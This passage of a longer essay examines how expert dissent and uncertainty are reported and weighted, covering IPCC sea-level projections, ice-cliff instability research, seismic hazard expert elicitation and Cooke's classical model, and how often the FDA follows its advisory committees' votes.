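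Germany proposed taking the ice-flow figure out of the table and discussing it only in the text, so that readers would know what the range covered. This would have lowered the upper limit slightly. Nobody supported the proposal. One reason the authors gave was that they could not recalculate the numbers quickly. The delegation also failed to get a second warning into the summary, which was that the models underestimated past sea-level rise. The models gave 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003, while measurements showed 1.8 mm. The chapter reported the shortfall and noted that the projections might therefore be too low. Germany could have asked for a footnote like Austria's, but Rahmstorf mentions no such request.

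### How readers took it

Many newspapers and blogs reported the panel's new sea-level projections as good news. According to Rahmstorf, some wrote that the panel had cut its upper limit from 88 cm in 2001 to 59 cm, and others gave the new limit as 43 cm, which was a central estimate from an earlier draft.

The comparison was wrong because the 88 cm included 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice. Without it, the 2001 models reached 70 cm in 2100. Stopping in 2095, the middle of the decade the new report used, takes off about 5 cm. Using the new report's narrower 90% interval takes off another 3 cm, leaving 62 cm, which is very close to 59 cm. The expected rise had hardly changed, and uncertainty about the ice sheets had grown.

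Some journalists missed the qualification, although it was in the table's heading and the text directly below the table, about as close to the figures as the Energy Department's dissent was to the claim about aluminium tubes. They could quote "18 to 59 cm" in a headline, but the summary gave no total that included the omitted ice loss. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a graphic based on the report, shows that such a total could have been drawn, with a dark bar for the models' range and a lighter extension for the extra ice loss.

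*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the panel's search for consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then fixed on the printed numbers. It added that policymakers also needed to know about the extremes that a consensus might leave out. Michael Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several of the panel's reports, according to an IEEE Spectrum interview with him.

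Long extracts in Grist give their case in more detail. The 2001 summary gave a figure for what West Antarctica might contribute after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica. They presumed that its authors could no longer agree on a number because recent observations had exposed the weakness of the models. The chapters discussed these limits, but the summary's caveats were often "cryptic or lost entirely". They thought the panel could have surveyed experts or extrapolated from past observations instead of relying on models that everyone knew to be incomplete. They also recalled that ozone researchers had played down chemical reactions missing from their models until 1985, when others reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which those reactions turned out to explain.

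Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group responsible for the report, and four colleagues replied in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the group to understate the risk. The summary partly supports them, since it states that its range excludes rapid changes and that larger values are possible. But the critics were right that a reader who wanted a number for planning would find only one complete range.

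Consensus may not have been the main cause of the gap. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist who feared much faster ice loss, blamed a wider "scientific reticence", researchers' reluctance to announce alarming results before they are sure of them. A cautious author working alone might also have left out a process that no model could simulate.

### The review of 2010

Another mistake led to a review of the panel's procedures. A different volume of the 2007 report claimed that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A reviewer had pointed its authors to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the region were growing. The authors noted that they had not been able to get the references, and left the claim in. In January 2010 the panel's leaders publicly expressed regret for the error. The United Nations and the panel then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science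 academies, to carry out the review.

The reviewers wanted lead authors to document that they had considered the full range of thoughtful scientific views, and review editors to make sure the report reflected genuine controversies. Authors could still give a reasonable view less weight, or describe it only briefly, if their professional judgement supported that. The reviewers worried about confirmation bias because some people had told them that chapters did not always cite views the lead authors rejected. As one remedy, they suggested that each chapter list every paper its authors had considered and explain how they had reached their conclusions.

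The panel adopted a first set of decisions in October 2010, including some on uncertainty, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010). A year later, in Kampala, the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures. The amended rules require authors to "consider" the range of views and to use the graded language for uncertainty. The requirement to consider views is weaker than the review's advice, because authors can consider a view and reject it without writing down why.

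Once a report is finished, the panel publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' answers. A patient reader can therefore find an objection that the authors rejected, which is how the reviewers traced the warning about the Himalayan glaciers, but few ministers will do this. The rules bar anyone from using the error-correction procedure to pursue a difference of opinion, so a scientist who loses the argument has to wait for the next report.

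### The dashed line of 2021

The panel's next full report, in 2013, gave a likely range for sea-level rise that reached 0.98 m by 2100 under the highest emissions. A sentence in its summary added that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by a further few tenths of a metre this century. The panel now gave a rough size for the extreme case, but still only in the text, outside the likely range.

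In August 2021 governments approved a summary that gave likely ranges for sea-level rise by 2100, relative to 1995–2014, from 0.28–0.55 m under very low emissions to 0.63–1.01 m under very high emissions. The summary also stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100, and 5 m by 2150, could not be ruled out under very high emissions.

The summary's graph of sea level shows the same possibility as a dashed line well above the shaded ranges. The line marks the 83rd percentile of projections that include poorly understood ice-sheet processes. In 2100 it reaches about 1.6 m above the level of 1995–2014, or about 1.75 m above that of 1900, the graph's baseline. According to the caption, the line is not part of the likely range.

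This was a clear improvement on 2007, because readers could now see both the range that the panel was prepared to defend and a figure for what might lie beyond it. However, the graph labels the line a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, while the text gives it low confidence. A reader may conclude that the panel had calculated a small probability, when it did not know the probability. The line is also based on very high emissions, which many energy researchers already considered unlikely by 2021.

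### Do ice cliffs collapse?

One of the processes behind the dashed line is marine ice-cliff instability. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them. In 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. If a shelf in front of a much thicker glacier disappeared, the glacier would end in a cliff. A cliff that stands more than about 100 m above the water may collapse under its own weight. Where the ground slopes down inland, each collapse exposes a taller cliff, so the retreat could sustain itself.

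A rough calculation shows which glaciers are at risk. Ice has a density of about 917 kg per cubic metre and seawater about 1,028, so ice that is just thick enough to rest on the bottom has

1 − 917/1,028 ≈ 11%

of its thickness above the water. A cliff of 100 m therefore needs ice about 900 m thick. Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica rests on ground that deepens inland, where the ice is much thicker than that.

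Robert DeConto and David Pollard put the collapse of tall ice cliffs into an ice-sheet model and reported in 2016 that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. They argued that this process helped explain why the sea stood several metres higher in past warm periods. Grooves that icebergs ploughed in the Antarctic seabed about 12,000 years ago also suggest that tall cliffs once broke up there.

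The evidence from the past was weaker than it had looked. In 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed the same model and found that it could match past sea levels without any collapsing cliffs. In the same year Fiona Clerc and colleagues calculated that a cliff would fail at the lower heights only if its ice shelf vanished within hours or days, because with more time the ice would flow and relieve the stress. In 2021 DeConto's group published new simulations with collapsing cliffs, in which Antarctica added about a third of a metre to sea level by 2100 under very high emissions.

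Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2024. They put a more physically based rule for cliff failure into three ice-sheet models and removed all the floating ice in front of Thwaites Glacier. The glacier's front did not retreat further this century in any of the models. They then forced the glacier back into deeper ground to expose a taller cliff, but the ice thinned and sped up, which slowed the collapse. They concluded that Thwaites is less vulnerable to this process than researchers had thought.

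Three models that agree are stronger evidence than the single model behind the earlier projections, but all three used the same rule for cliff failure, so an error in that rule would affect them all. The study covers one region and one century. It also does not show that West Antarctica is safe, since warm seawater can melt the glaciers from below and make them retreat without any cliffs collapsing. Naomi Ochwat and colleagues reported in 2025 that Hektoria, a much smaller glacier on the Antarctic Peninsula, had lost about 8 km of grounded ice in two months. They attributed this to thin ice lifting off a flat bed and breaking up, which is another way a glacier can retreat fast.

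Even if the new evidence ruled out collapsing cliffs, the dashed line would lose only part of its support. The 2021 report based the line partly on DeConto's simulations and partly on a survey of ice-sheet experts, which gave more weight to those who had done better on test questions. The experts were considering every way the ice might fail, not only cliff collapse.

### What coastal planners did with each report

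Planners responded to the 2007 report very differently from the newspapers. The planners' high-end figures for 2100 use slightly different starting years, and some are for local coasts, but they are close enough to compare.

| Guidance | High-end rise by 2100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Delta Committee, 2008 | 1.3 m | Its own review by experts |
| US Army Corps of Engineers, 2009 | 1.5 m | A National Research Council curve from 1987 |
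| UK climate projections, 2009 | 1.9 m | Partly sea-level rise in an earlier warm period |
| New South Wales, 2009 | 0.9 m | The panel's 2007 figures, with additions |
| US federal agencies, 2012 | 2.0 m | Limits on how fast glaciers can flow |
| US federal agencies, 2017 | 2.5 m | Newer studies, including work on ice cliffs |
| US federal agencies, 2022 | 2.0 m | The panel's 2021 projections, including the low-confidence set |

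The best evidence that planners read the qualification below the 2007 table comes from New South Wales. Its officials started with the top of the 2007 range, 0.59 m. They could add an allowance for faster ice flow because the qualification gave a figure for it, 0.2 m. They added another 0.14 m because the sea off their coast was expected to rise more than average, and rounded the total down to 0.9 m.

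The others went further than the panel. The Army Corps explained that it set its highest curve above the panel's upper limits from 2001 and 2007 to allow for rapid loss of polar ice. British scientists developed their extreme scenario with the planners of London's flood defences, who needed to know whether they could adapt the Thames Barrier or its successor to a very bad outcome. Like the reader in the dam example, these planners could want to prepare for an outcome even if they thought it improbable.

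Two American high-end figures fell after 2021, when they should have risen if the placement of the dashed line had changed planners' practice. Federal agencies had used 2 m since 2012, and in 2022 they dropped their 2.5 m scenario because they thought it less plausible by 2100. California had told planners of its most critical projects to consider about 3 m, but in 2024 it lowered its highest scenario to about 2 m. Both changes came before Morlighem's study, and the reduced estimates from DeConto's group are more likely to have contributed to them.

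New Zealand's 2024 guidance drew on the same 2021 report but based its recommended scenarios on projections that the panel had given medium confidence. It took the upper part of that range as its high case instead of using the dashed line.

The 2021 report probably made planners' work easier. Along with the summary, researchers released projections for individual coasts, including low-confidence ones, so planners no longer had to assemble a high-end figure from separate studies. These numbers helped planners more than the line's position on the graph did, and the panel could not have supplied them in 2007, when it had no model of the process. Newspaper readers and ministers had more to gain from the dashed line itself, because they are unlikely to add up figures from a footnote. It is harder to tell whether the line changed what they believed, because the main range had also risen by 2021,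 to about a metre under the highest emissions.

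## Weighting an outlying expert in earthquake hazard studies

When experts express their views as numbers, an analyst can combine them into one estimate that includes the dissenter's. The argument is then about how much weight the dissenter's number should carry. The survey of ice-sheet experts behind the UN climate panel's dashed line used test questions to set the weights. Engineers who protect nuclear plants against earthquakes had faced this problem in the 1980s, when one expert's estimates were high enough to dominate the combined result.

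A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. The analyst needs some experts to estimate where earthquakes will start, how often they will occur and how large they will be, and ground-motion experts to estimate how hard the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that competent experts can interpret the limited data very differently.

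### Two studies of the same plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, had Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimate the earthquake hazard at all 69 sites east of the Rocky Mountains with operating plants. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, covered most of the same sites. Both published their main results in 1989, and Livermore's mean hazard estimates were much higher at most sites.

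*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) explains that EPRI and Livermore had used their experts differently. At EPRI, a few analysts held workshops, chose three ground-motion models and decided the weight of each. Livermore asked each ground-motion expert to assign weights to a set of models. Its staff kept discussion to a minimum to avoid influencing the experts, then combined their answers.

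One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, whom later analysts called Expert 5, chose a model that produced very high hazard estimates. Its developers had estimated shaking in the East from western records, using intensity, which rates an earthquake by visible effects such as cracked walls. Other specialists questioned their assumptions. By 1987 Livermore had recognised that Expert 5's input could dominate the upper end of its results, especially for plants built on rock. Analysts later compared versions of the study with and without Expert 5.

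The medians of the two studies were much closer than the means. The Department of Energy (1992), which had nuclear sites of its own to protect, noted that Livermore's estimates roughly followed a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For such a distribution

mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the width of the bell curve in natural logarithms. Take two invented studies with the same median, one with σ = 1 and the other with σ = 2. The first has a mean 1.6 times the median and the second a mean 7.4 times the median. They agree about the middle and differ more than fourfold about the mean, only because one expresses more uncertainty.

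Expert 5 accounted for only part of the difference between the two studies. According to the Department of Energy, Livermore's experts had used more ground-motion models than EPRI's analysts, covering a wider range of opinion. EPRI may also have understated the uncertainty about ground motion. Dropping Expert 5 would have brought the studies closer together but would not have shown that the lower estimate was right. A working group at the department chose to start from the medians, which it considered stable, rather than the means, and added a correction for the spread of the estimates.

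### Four ways to combine five estimates

In an invented example, five experts estimate how often damaging shaking will hit a plant. Four say once every 100,000 years, and the fifth says once every 1,000 years.

| Method | Yearly frequency | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 0.000208 | What frequency should we expect if each expert has a one-in-five chance of being right? |
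| Median | 0.00001 | What does the middle expert think? |
| Geometric mean | about 0.000025 | What is the typical order of magnitude of the estimates? |
| Mean with 2% weight on the outlier | about 0.00003 | What frequency should we expect if the outlier has a one-in-fifty chance of being right? |

The five estimates sum to 0.00104, so their equal-weight mean is about 0.00021. The outlier accounts for 0.001 of that sum, or 96%. The mean is far from every expert's estimate, at about 20 times the figure given by four of them and about a fifth of the outlier's.

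The median would stay the same even if the outlier had said 0.1, or once in ten years. It is therefore a fair summary of the panel but a poor guide for an owner deciding how much to spend on protection, because the owner must allow for the chance that the outlier is right.

The analyst calculates the geometric mean by multiplying the five estimates and taking the fifth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. An estimate 100 times too high then affects the result no more than one 100 times too low. But if any expert gives an estimate of zero, the result is zero, whatever the other estimates are.

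Statisticians call the weighted versions of the two means opinion pools. If expert i gives the estimate pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one, then

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

logarithmic pool = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ.

When the experts give whole probability distributions, the analyst must also rescale the logarithmic pool so that its probabilities add up to one. The last row of the table is a linear pool that gives the outlier a weight of 2% and divides the other 98% among the remaining experts. Even at 2%, the outlier's estimate accounts for two thirds of the result, and a weight of just over 1% would make the result twice the majority's figure. Whether the outlier should get 20%, 2% or 0.2% therefore matters more than a modest change in the other four experts' estimates.

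A low outlier changes the equal-weight mean far less than a high one. If the fifth expert had said 0.0000001, the mean would be about 0.000008, only 20% below the majority's estimate. Budnitz and colleagues therefore see no reason to argue over the weight of an expert whose estimate hardly changes the answer. This saves time, but experts who think the danger is small will seldom have to defend their weight, while those who think it is large usually will.

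### Who puts the views together

In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee under Robert Budnitz. Some sponsors and participants wanted it to resolve the differences between the two studies. The committee concluded that such differences came mainly from how analysts handled their experts, not from the earth science, so it decided to recommend a better procedure instead.

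The procedure that Budnitz and colleagues proposed requires somebody to take responsibility for the combined result. An analyst may not simply average the experts' answers. The amount of work required depends on how contentious a question is and how much it affects the hazard.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reviews the published work and estimates the range of informed opinion. |
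| 2 | The integrator also contacts the people who hold the main views. |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together to debate, then makes the estimate. |
| 4 | A facilitator-integrator, usually a team of two or three, leads a panel of experts who each make an estimate, and combines the results. |

At level 4, panel members must act as evaluators who weigh every credible model, rather than as proponents of their own. Each member answers the main questions twice. She first gives her own estimate and her uncertainty about it, then estimates what all the informed specialists in the field would conclude if they had seen the same data and heard the same discussions. An expert can therefore report that her estimate is higher than most of her colleagues would give, and that she stands by it.

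The committee distinguished four kinds of consensus: on a single value, a probability distribution, a description of the panel's range of views, or a description of the whole field's range. It sought only the last, which did not require the experts to agree on the science. In the committee's trial workshops, ground-motion experts differed over which model they would choose if they could use only one, but their answers were very similar when they assigned weights to all the models.

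The workshops also uncovered unintended disagreements, which arose because people had understood a term or question differently. Thomas Fingar noticed something similar at the National Intelligence Council, where dissents became rarer once analysts had to explain their reasons.

### When equal weights may be dropped

With equal weights, the integrator doesn't have to say who the best expert is, and Budnitz and colleagues hoped that most panels would end up using them. They set three conditions for equal weighting. The experts must be independent of one another or, more realistically, depend on shared data and models to the same degree. They must also be equally credible, and the panel must be a fair sample of the field.

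An outlier can break the last condition. The committee defines an outlier as someone whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who, in the opinion of the integrator and the other members, cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. Its example is an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, could occur throughout the Northwest. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that opinion a weight of 20%. If the expert admits that only one specialist in a hundred would agree, a weight of 1% represents the field better. That weight lowers the mean in the invented example to about 0.00002.

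The committee chose this argument because the integrator can make it by judging whether the view is representative, without judging whether it is correct. But the resulting weight still depends on how many experts hold the view, counted across the whole field instead of the panel, and most of a field can be wrong. This method would have given a small weight to the State Department's analysts on Iraq's nuclear programme, for example.

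The committee considers an expert an outlier only if the expert's view lacks solid support, which gives some protection to a lone expert with good data. However, the people who judge the data are the ones who disagree with the expert. The committee wanted the expert to have every opportunity to argue before the panel and the reviewers that the view is representative, which is different from arguing that it is right.

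A hazard study for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, also allowed its organisers to consider removing an expert who advocated one model to the exclusion of all others. This rule is fair for experts hired to evaluate models, but it is harder on one who has evaluated them all and found only one convincing.

The integrator may also do without numerical weights. Suppose two experts give different probability curves because they disagree about one piece of evidence. The integrator might decide that the evidence is irrelevant at low values but can't be dismissed at moderate ones, and draw a combined curve that moves between the two. This method uses the experts' reasons, which averaging ignores, but gives the integrator a lot of freedom.

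### What the study must document

That freedom makes the records important, and Budnitz and colleagues divide them into two tiers. The published report must name the people professionally responsible for the study, describe its methods, print each expert's map of earthquake sources, and give the range of uncertainty in the results as well as the mean. The analysts keep a much larger set of files with every individual hazard curve and its weight, so that a reviewer can test other assumptions without repeating the whole study.

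Each panel member also records both her own position and her estimate of the field's. If the integrator draws a combined curve by judgement, the report has to include the individual curves, the experts' arguments and the integrator's reasons. An outlier's position may then be fully recorded even if it has almost no influence on the mean. A reader who thinks the outlier in the example deserves 10% can recalculate the mean as about 0.00011. In practice this mainly helps engineers and regulators, because few others will ask for the second tier of files.

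Independent reviewers check the work. For level 4 studies, the committee recommended that they follow the project from the start, when mistakes in handling the experts are still easy to correct. Reviewers who stay that close to the project may lose some objectivity. The review panel's reports may include minority views.

The National Research Council reviewed the procedure and called it a substantial contribution, but noted that the committee mainly addressed how to elicit and combine opinions, not how to calculate hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission connects the procedure to its rule that an applicant must address the uncertainty in estimating the earthquake a plant has to withstand. Neither the review nor the rule tests whether the resulting estimates are more accurate, and nobody can check this directly for events that happen once in 100,000 years.

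### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the classical model, which weights experts by their measured performance. Experts answer the study's questions along with a set of test questions whose answers are known to the analyst but not to them. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a typical use. Each expert privately gave a lowest plausible, best and highest plausible estimate of the price change for each type of food. The experts who had been most accurate and informative on the test questions contributed most to the combined forecast.

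In the usual version, an expert gives three numbers for each quantity: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into the bands. Let p stand for these expected shares, s for the actual shares and N for the number of test questions. The analyst calculates

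2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a flat spread over all plausible values. Multiplying the two scores gives the weight, before the analyst scales the weights to add up to one.

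Three invented experts each answer 20 test questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers would fall in the four bands.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 80% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 20% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3 | under 0.1% |

C gives the narrowest ranges, but half the true answers fall outside them, so C has almost no influence. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains that the analyst can also set a cutoff below which an expert's weight is zero. The strongest argument for the method is that weight depends on the test rather than on how many colleagues agree, so an outlier who passes keeps a large weight.

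In 2013 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used the model to combine glaciologists' estimates of how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100. The median was 29 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. Bamber and four colleagues, including Cooke, repeated the exercise with 22 experts in 2019, and the UN climate panel used their results. Nobody can check estimates for 2100 yet, so the test questions had to be about other quantities. An expert who judges those well may still misjudge whether tall ice cliffs will collapse.

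### Does the advantage last?

Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens compared the model against equal weighting in 45 studies, and the model scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two problems with this comparison. Cooke and Goossens scored the combined estimates with the same formula that had set the weights. They also used the same test questions for both purposes, so the comparison could not show how well the weights would work on new questions.

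Robert Clemen tried a fairer test in 2008. He left out one test question at a time, set the weights using the remaining questions, and used those weights to predict the answer to the omitted question. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in nine of his 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce nine or more wins about one time in five.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 newer studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the other 20% to check them. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. The probability of that happening in so many studies by chance is about 0.001. But on the 20% used for checking, Cooke's weights gave less well calibrated estimates than equal weights did, and scored higher only because their ranges were about half as wide. A narrower range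 may help someone choosing between two designs, but an engineer worried about rare extremes has more reason to prefer equal weights.

The number of test questions is another difficulty. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an objection by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that ten questions are too few to establish whether someone is well calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. Among the invented experts, twenty questions are plenty to identify C as poorly calibrated. But a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as B one time in ten, so B may have lost most of the weight through bad luck.

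The method may therefore be better at removing very poor experts than at ranking good ones. An experiment with language models in place of human experts is consistent with this. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that simple averaging performed well when all the models were strong, but worse when unreliable ones were included. Cooke's weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not the best on every measure. Organisers who have already chosen a panel's members carefully have less to gain from the test.

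### Why nine experts may be worth fewer than two

Cooke's weights measure each expert separately, so they do not show whether several experts are repeating the same mistake. Suppose n experts are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two correlate at r. The error variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The average of m independent experts has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

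m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With nine experts and r = 0.5, m is 9 divided by 5, or 1.8, so the nine are equivalent to fewer than two independent experts. Adding more experts with the same r cannot raise m above 1/r, which is 2.

Two other equally accurate experts who worked entirely separately and reached a different answer would together deserve slightly more weight than the nine. But dissenters can share evidence too. The two hydrologists in the dam example relied on the same layers of silt, and if their errors also correlated at 0.5, together they would count as only 1.3 independent experts.

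In the earthquake example, the four experts who agree would count as 1.6 independent experts at the same correlation. If the analyst averages the logarithms of the estimates, an equally accurate outlier with independent errors would then deserve 38% of the weight instead of 20%. This correction raises the outlier's weight, while the committee's argument about representativeness would lower it. Neither result is safe without more information about the experts, because the formula assumes that they are equally accurate, which Expert 5's critics disputed. Expert 5's model may have been independent of the others mainly because it relied on a doubtful conversion.

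A level 4 panel deliberately makes its members more alike by giving them all the same data and models. If they all depend on that material to the same degree, equal weights remain correct. Each member is better informed, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts would be.

Test questions can overlap as well. If the errors on 20 questions correlate at 0.3, the questions provide about as much information as three independent ones, which is too little to tell A from B. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction of this kind for the calibration score.

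### When there are no test questions

Without test questions, the analyst cannot calculate calibration scores. Information scores are still available, but using them alone would reward C for having the narrowest ranges. The analyst cannot measure the correlation r either, because that requires a record of past errors. The analyst can list the data and models the experts share and guess r from those, but two careful people may guess 0.3 and 0.7, which would make the nine experts equivalent to 2.6 or 1.4 independent ones.

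Earlier cases have shown weaknesses in the usual substitutes. Reputation did not settle the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, because each side had a recognised authority. If the experts rate one another, the majority will probably rate its own members highly. Equal weights on a panel of five give any outlier a one-in-five chance of being right, which may be far too high or too low.

Sometimes part of the question is testable. A new moderate earthquake in the East can show which ground-motion model best predicted the shaking, though nobody can wait 100,000 years to check a frequency. The analyst then has to argue that a model that works for moderate earthquakes also works for large ones.

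The analyst can leave the outlier's weight open and calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose strengthening a plant is worth the money only if damaging shaking occurs more than 0.00005 times a year on average. If four experts estimate a rate of 0.00001 and one estimates 0.001, the weighted mean reaches that threshold when the outlier's weight is about 4%. The owner then only has to judge whether the outlier's chance of being right is above or below 4%, and doesn't need to choose between weights of 10% and 20%, because either would justify the work.

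## What experiments and voting records show about readers of divided advice

To learn whether real readers weigh a dissent as carefully as the plant owner in the last example, researchers need many cases that show both how divided the experts were and what the reader then decided. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, provides hundreds of them. When a decision is difficult, the agency can ask a committee of outside specialists for advice. The members vote in public, and the agency is free to ignore the result.

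### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found that the FDA did what the committee's majority advised after 78% of 376 meetings held from 2008 to 2015. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that it followed the majority in 88% of 298 votes on medicines from 2010 to 2021. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that it did so after 85% of 88 meetings. They counted three tied votes as advice the FDA had not followed, and without those ties their figure is also 88%.

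Part of the gap between 78% and 88% comes from the years the studies covered. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, almost half of the agency's refusals to follow favourable advice came in 2008 and 2009, before the period that Daval and colleagues studied. The rules for matching a vote to an action also matter. Brennan (2019) reports in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that Zhang and colleagues gave the agency a year to act and found that it failed to follow 13 of 27 votes on safety questions, such as adding a warning to a label. Daval and colleagues, who followed the drugs until November 2022, found that it failed to follow 3 of 26.

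In the earlier study, the agency departed from favourable and unfavourable advice at nearly the same rate. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the agency was stricter than its advisers after 23% of favourable recommendations and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones. It was stricter in 62 cases and more lenient in 21, mainly because the committees had made about two and a half times as many favourable recommendations as unfavourable ones.

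The FDA often ends up approving drugs that its advisers voted against. Daval and colleagues found that one year after the vote, the agency had followed 85% of the recommendations to approve a new drug and 88% of those to reject one. By November 2022, it had followed 97% of the recommendations to approve and 67% of those to reject. Among the drugs it approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. A company can run another trial in two years, so many of these late approvals don't mean that the agency overruled its advisers on the evidence they had seen.

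High agreement does not prove influence either. The agency may have found its advisers convincing, but Daval and colleagues give two other explanations. The advisers may have predicted what the agency was going to do anyway, or the agency may have set up the meeting to favour the answer it wanted.

There have been fewer votes to study since then. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies in which the agency went against three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. If the rate were still 16%, three or more departures in seven votes would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a change in attitude. The decline in meetings is clearer. The National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (2026) reports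 14 advisory meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 the year before. George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said of the panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Officials who find divided advice inconvenient can stop convening panels, and rules about where a panel prints its dissents then have no effect.

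### Split votes and hard cases

Zhang and colleagues also found that the agency follows split votes less often than near-unanimous ones. They measured consensus as the share of members who voted with the majority, and BioWorld (2019) reports a p-value below 0.001 for the link between this share and the agency following the advice. The link is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure how strong it is. Conflicts of interest, press coverage and speeches by members of the public had no detectable effect. Joseph Ross, a co-author, told MedCity News that consensus was the only variable that predicted departures from the advice, although the paper also names safety questions. Daval and colleagues did not sort their results by vote margin.

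Exceptions occur in both directions. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a committee had voted almost unanimously against it. In the data of Daval and colleagues, five votes were tied, and the agency approved four of those drugs.

Agencies may follow split votes less often because dissent weakens a recommendation in their eyes, but hard cases can produce the same pattern even if nobody at the agency looks at the vote. In an invented example, an agency ignores its advisers and relies on its own staff for 100 drugs. The evidence is clear for 50 of them. The committee is nearly unanimous on each, and the staff independently reach the same answer on 48. The evidence is balanced for the other 50, so the committee splits, and the staff agree with the majority on only 30. A researcher would find that the agency "followed" 96% of the near-unanimous votes and 60% of the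 split ones. The overall rate would be 78%, the same rate Zhang and colleagues found.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted their regression for several features of the meetings and products, but variables such as press coverage and unmet medical need do not measure how close the evidence was. Their account of the agency's behaviour fits the hard-case explanation well. A committee has to vote on the day of the meeting, while the agency can wait and ask the company for more data. The agency has most reason to wait when the evidence is uncertain, which is also when the advisers are most likely to disagree.

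Sometimes the agency also has information the committee lacked. In 2019 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 8 to 5 to delay a decision on selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, until a larger trial was complete. The FDA approved the drug anyway, relying partly on confidential early data from that trial, so the closeness of the vote does not fully explain its decision. Critics, including one of the advisers, thought the agency should have waited.

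A third possibility is that the dissenters' arguments persuade the agency. Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree* notes that the FDA says it pays more attention to the reasoning behind votes than to the totals. If so, the agency finds a split panel easier to overrule because the minority has given it good reasons to do so. Looking for those reasons in the agency's published reviews would tell researchers more than another comparison of vote margins.

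### What a vote leaves out

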